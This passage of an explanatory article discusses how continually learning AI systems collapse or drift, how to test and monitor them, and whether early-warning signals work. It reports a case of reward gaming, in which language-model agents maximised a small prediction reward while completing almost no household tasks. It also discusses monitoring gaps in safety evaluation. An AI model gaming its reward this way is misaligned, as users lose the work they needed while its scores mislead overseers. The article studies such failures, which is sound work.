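Some failures hardly depend on the learning rate. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studies models that are rewarded for agreeing with their own majority vote. Their accuracy can improve at first and then collapse, sometimes until the model gives the same answer to every problem. In Ding's model, each of N training problems has its own parameter, and all of them share another. Each problem's own parameter gradually makes the model more confident of its current answer. Any imbalance in the shared parameter pushes every problem towards the same answer, and this push grows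 as long as the model is undecided.

With more problems, each one receives a smaller share of the training and stays undecided for longer. Collapse follows when N exceeds about

ln(1/δ)/(λ²G)

where δ is the size of the random imbalance that starts the process, λ is the strength of the sharing, and G is larger when the model starts out less confident. The learning rate speeds up both sides of this race equally. It affects the threshold only through δ, which is proportional to its square root. If δ is 0.01, cutting the learning rate a hundredfold raises the critical number of problems by only half. The rate test would show the same collapse arriving later, and an engineer should conclude that slower training is not the remedy.

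### Cutting the loop

The last test keeps the learning rule and its speed but takes the training data from another source, such as a frozen copy, a recording or another agent. If a failure disappears, it depended on the agent learning from its own behaviour. The Fixed Generation control, in which a frozen copy wrote the text, is an example of this test.

Cutting the loop between acting and learning can also do harm, because the loop corrects errors as well as causing them. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained pairs of identical game-playing networks on the same stream of data, with only one of each pair choosing the actions. The active network learned well, but the passive one generally did not. After 100 million steps, the two preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, averaged over 57 Atari games. In about 12 of the games, the passive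 network greatly overestimated the value of some actions, a mistake an active agent would discover by trying them.

A comparison with models A, B and C under the settings in the first column shows why the tests work best together. In the last column, a copy frozen at the start supplies all the data.

| Model | Frozen copy | Learning at half speed | Data from a frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with r = 0.3: cycles between habits | Settles | Same cycle, about twice as long | θ drifts in one direction |
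| B, with β = 2 and λ = 1: ends in one of two states | Settles | Same two possible outcomes | θ settles at a value set by the copy |
| C, with ε = 3: oscillates | Settles | Oscillation dies away | θ drifts in one direction |

The frozen copy settles in all three models, and cutting the loop stops the cycling in both A and C. Only changing the speed distinguishes A from C, so that test is needed to find out which of the two would stop cycling if learning were slower.

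A tester can also cut a narrower link. In a small language model trained by majority vote, Ding removed only the parameter direction that moves all answers together. The collapse disappeared, and it came back when Ding restored that direction. Restoring the link is a necessary check because removing a part can change a system in ways unrelated to the loop.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, used similar tests on language-model agents that earned a small extra reward for predicting what they would see next. In a simulated household, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks. The training method divides each reward by the spread of rewards within a group of attempts. When every attempt fails, this division greatly amplifies the small prediction reward. Removing only the division restored performance to the level of agents without the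 extra reward.

### Early-warning signals

All four tests interfere with the system or require a copy of it, whereas early-warning signals require only a record of its behaviour. The two standard signals are rising variance (larger fluctuations) and rising autocorrelation (each measurement more closely resembles the one before it).

Both follow from critical slowing down. Suppose that small disturbances die away at rate a, and that random noise of strength D keeps creating new ones. In the long run,

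variance = D/a

autocorrelation = e^(−aΔt)

where Δt is the time between measurements. As a falls towards zero, disturbances last longer and pile up. In the fold model, moving θ from −1 to −0.01 lowers a from 2 to 0.2. The variance then rises tenfold and, with Δt = 1, the autocorrelation rises from 0.14 to 0.82.

Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, compare this with a ball in a bowl that gradually becomes shallower. In rate-induced tipping, the bowl moves but keeps its shape, so the usual reason to expect a warning is missing.

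A warning may still appear, but late. Ritchie and Sieber added noise to the model of Ashwin and colleagues and raised the parameter at 94% of the critical speed. When the parameter was moving fastest, autocorrelation had only just begun to rise and variance had not noticeably changed. Tipping was most likely a little later, so both signals rose only shortly before it.

In the earlier equations for steady learning, with μ = 1 and learning at speed v, the live system recovers from disturbances at rate 2√(1 − v), while every frozen copy recovers at rate 2. At v = 0.99, the live rate is only 0.2. Monitoring the running system could therefore reveal a danger that tests on frozen copies would miss. But if learning sped up suddenly, behaviour could escape before anyone had collected enough data to detect the slower recovery.

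Warnings can also fail before an ordinary bifurcation, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence of safety. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that stable parts of a system can hide the part that is losing stability. For example, suppose a monitor records the sum of 100 independent signals, each with a variance of 1. If one signal's variance rises to 10, the variance of the sum rises only from 100 to 109.

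False alarms are common too. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) warns that a single shock can raise the variance, and recommends checking that the autocorrelation rises as well. In a learning agent, a new batch of unusual data could be such a shock. Researchers can also overrate a signal if they test it only on systems known to have tipped. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) describes this bias in studies of past climates.

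### Attempts to predict changes in training

Researchers have recently looked for warning signs in neural networks, mostly using signals other than variance and autocorrelation. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) stays close to the original idea by measuring, among other things, how long performance takes to recover from a disturbance. It reports that changes inside the network precede a collapse in performance. But it established this order by looking back from known collapses, so it does not yet show that these changes can be used to forecast one.

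Xu measured how much swapping the order of two updates changes the resulting weights. This difference rose before generalisation in all 15 grokking runs on the bracket task and in 11 of 12 on the command task. Another signal, based on how far the weights' path spread beyond a single direction, came before generalisation on the bracket task but after it on the command task.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, argues that such signals need to be tested as forecasts, which includes counting false alarms in runs where the change never happens. One of Howe's signals seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning in small grokking networks, but it then failed a test planned in advance because it raised alarms in networks that could not generalise. The signal had mostly been detecting changes the experimenter made to training.

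A more specific signal, the formation of a component that attends to the previous token, did better. Howe trained 30 small language models and used this signal to predict when each would learn to continue a sequence by copying from an earlier occurrence. The component forms before the model learns the skill, and it gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of training. It produced no false alarms in 15 runs that could not learn the skill.

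In a second artificial language, where the component was useful for other reasons, the warning was a false alarm in all 10 such runs. Also requiring an early sign of copying in the model's output removed these errors. When Howe halved the learning rate, the warning came 2.27 times as many steps before the event. Across 80 runs with different settings, it typically came about 84% of the way to the event.

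*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning agents changed their strategy about 15 steps before their reward collapsed. It suggests saving a checkpoint and lowering the learning rate when the number of turns per episode exceeds 1.5 times its usual level, but calls this threshold a rule of thumb. Wang's warning rule detected all three of the collapses not used to design it, 13 to 73 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. This is promising, but a rule that catches only 37% of collapses would still have a 5% chance of detecting all three.

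### What a test of a frozen checkpoint establishes

A test of a frozen checkpoint shows how the agent behaves at one value of θ, on the inputs the testers tried. To apply the result to later versions, we need a limit on how fast the tested behaviour can change. Suppose a model passes a safety test with 5 points to spare, and no update can change its score by more than 0.01 points. The result then holds for at least 500 updates, or about a month if one arrives every 1.5 hours.

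Past updates cannot guarantee a limit on how much later updates will change behaviour, because near a fold even a small update can change it completely. Limiting how far the weights move does not guarantee this either, as the example of the language model that learned from its own text shows.

Developers who release updates one at a time can test each version before users receive it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends a fixed set of test scenarios, gradual release and a checkpoint to return to. It also says there is little direct evidence so far for automatically recertifying systems that update continuously. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) points out that strict tests delay useful improvements, and suggests reserving the strictest for systems with high-impact tools.

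A test that compares each version of a model only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. If every update lowers the score by 0.1 points and the test rejects only losses above 0.5, the model could lose 10 points over 100 updates without failing once. *Thomson* (2026), an account of further training on an existing model, measures changes against the starting checkpoint, which would catch this decline.

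### Disagreements about models that keep learning

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that a safety evaluation becomes out of date as the model learns. It proposes a new evaluation whenever drift passes a set limit, records of what the model has learned, and checks on whether the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour remain intact. It acknowledges that suitable tools for these checks do not exist yet.

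Testing more often also changes the model more, because a model that learns from everything it processes learns from its tests too. Evaluators can avoid this by testing a copy and discarding it. But developers may still choose updates by test score, which favours versions that happen to do well on those tests. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore says that the final evaluation must be independent of the scores used for selection.

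Pacchiardi and colleagues think testing every version is impractical when a general-purpose system learns separately for each user. They would instead let copies learn from many simulated histories before release, pausing learning at intervals to test them. They would then use the results to train monitors to predict how a live system will change as it learns. They recognise that chaos or undiscovered attractors could make these predictions fail, so they also ask developers to build systems whose learning is easier to predict. They propose this as a research plan and do not demonstrate it on a working system.

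Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, object to treating the frozen model as the natural standard. They argue that an agent should keep learning after release if it still receives a reward signal and its world is too complex to master in advance. The environment can still change after θ is frozen, so a policy that passed its tests can later become unsuitable. They think that fixing a policy after training only postpones the problem.

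In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that learns online how to match drivers with passengers. Every match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. Before the full release, Lyft ran switchback experiments, which alternate between two algorithms over time. Behdin and colleagues report that the new system brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year.

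Unlike a test on recorded data, a switchback experiment lets the market react to each algorithm, but it captures only the reactions that settle before the next switch.
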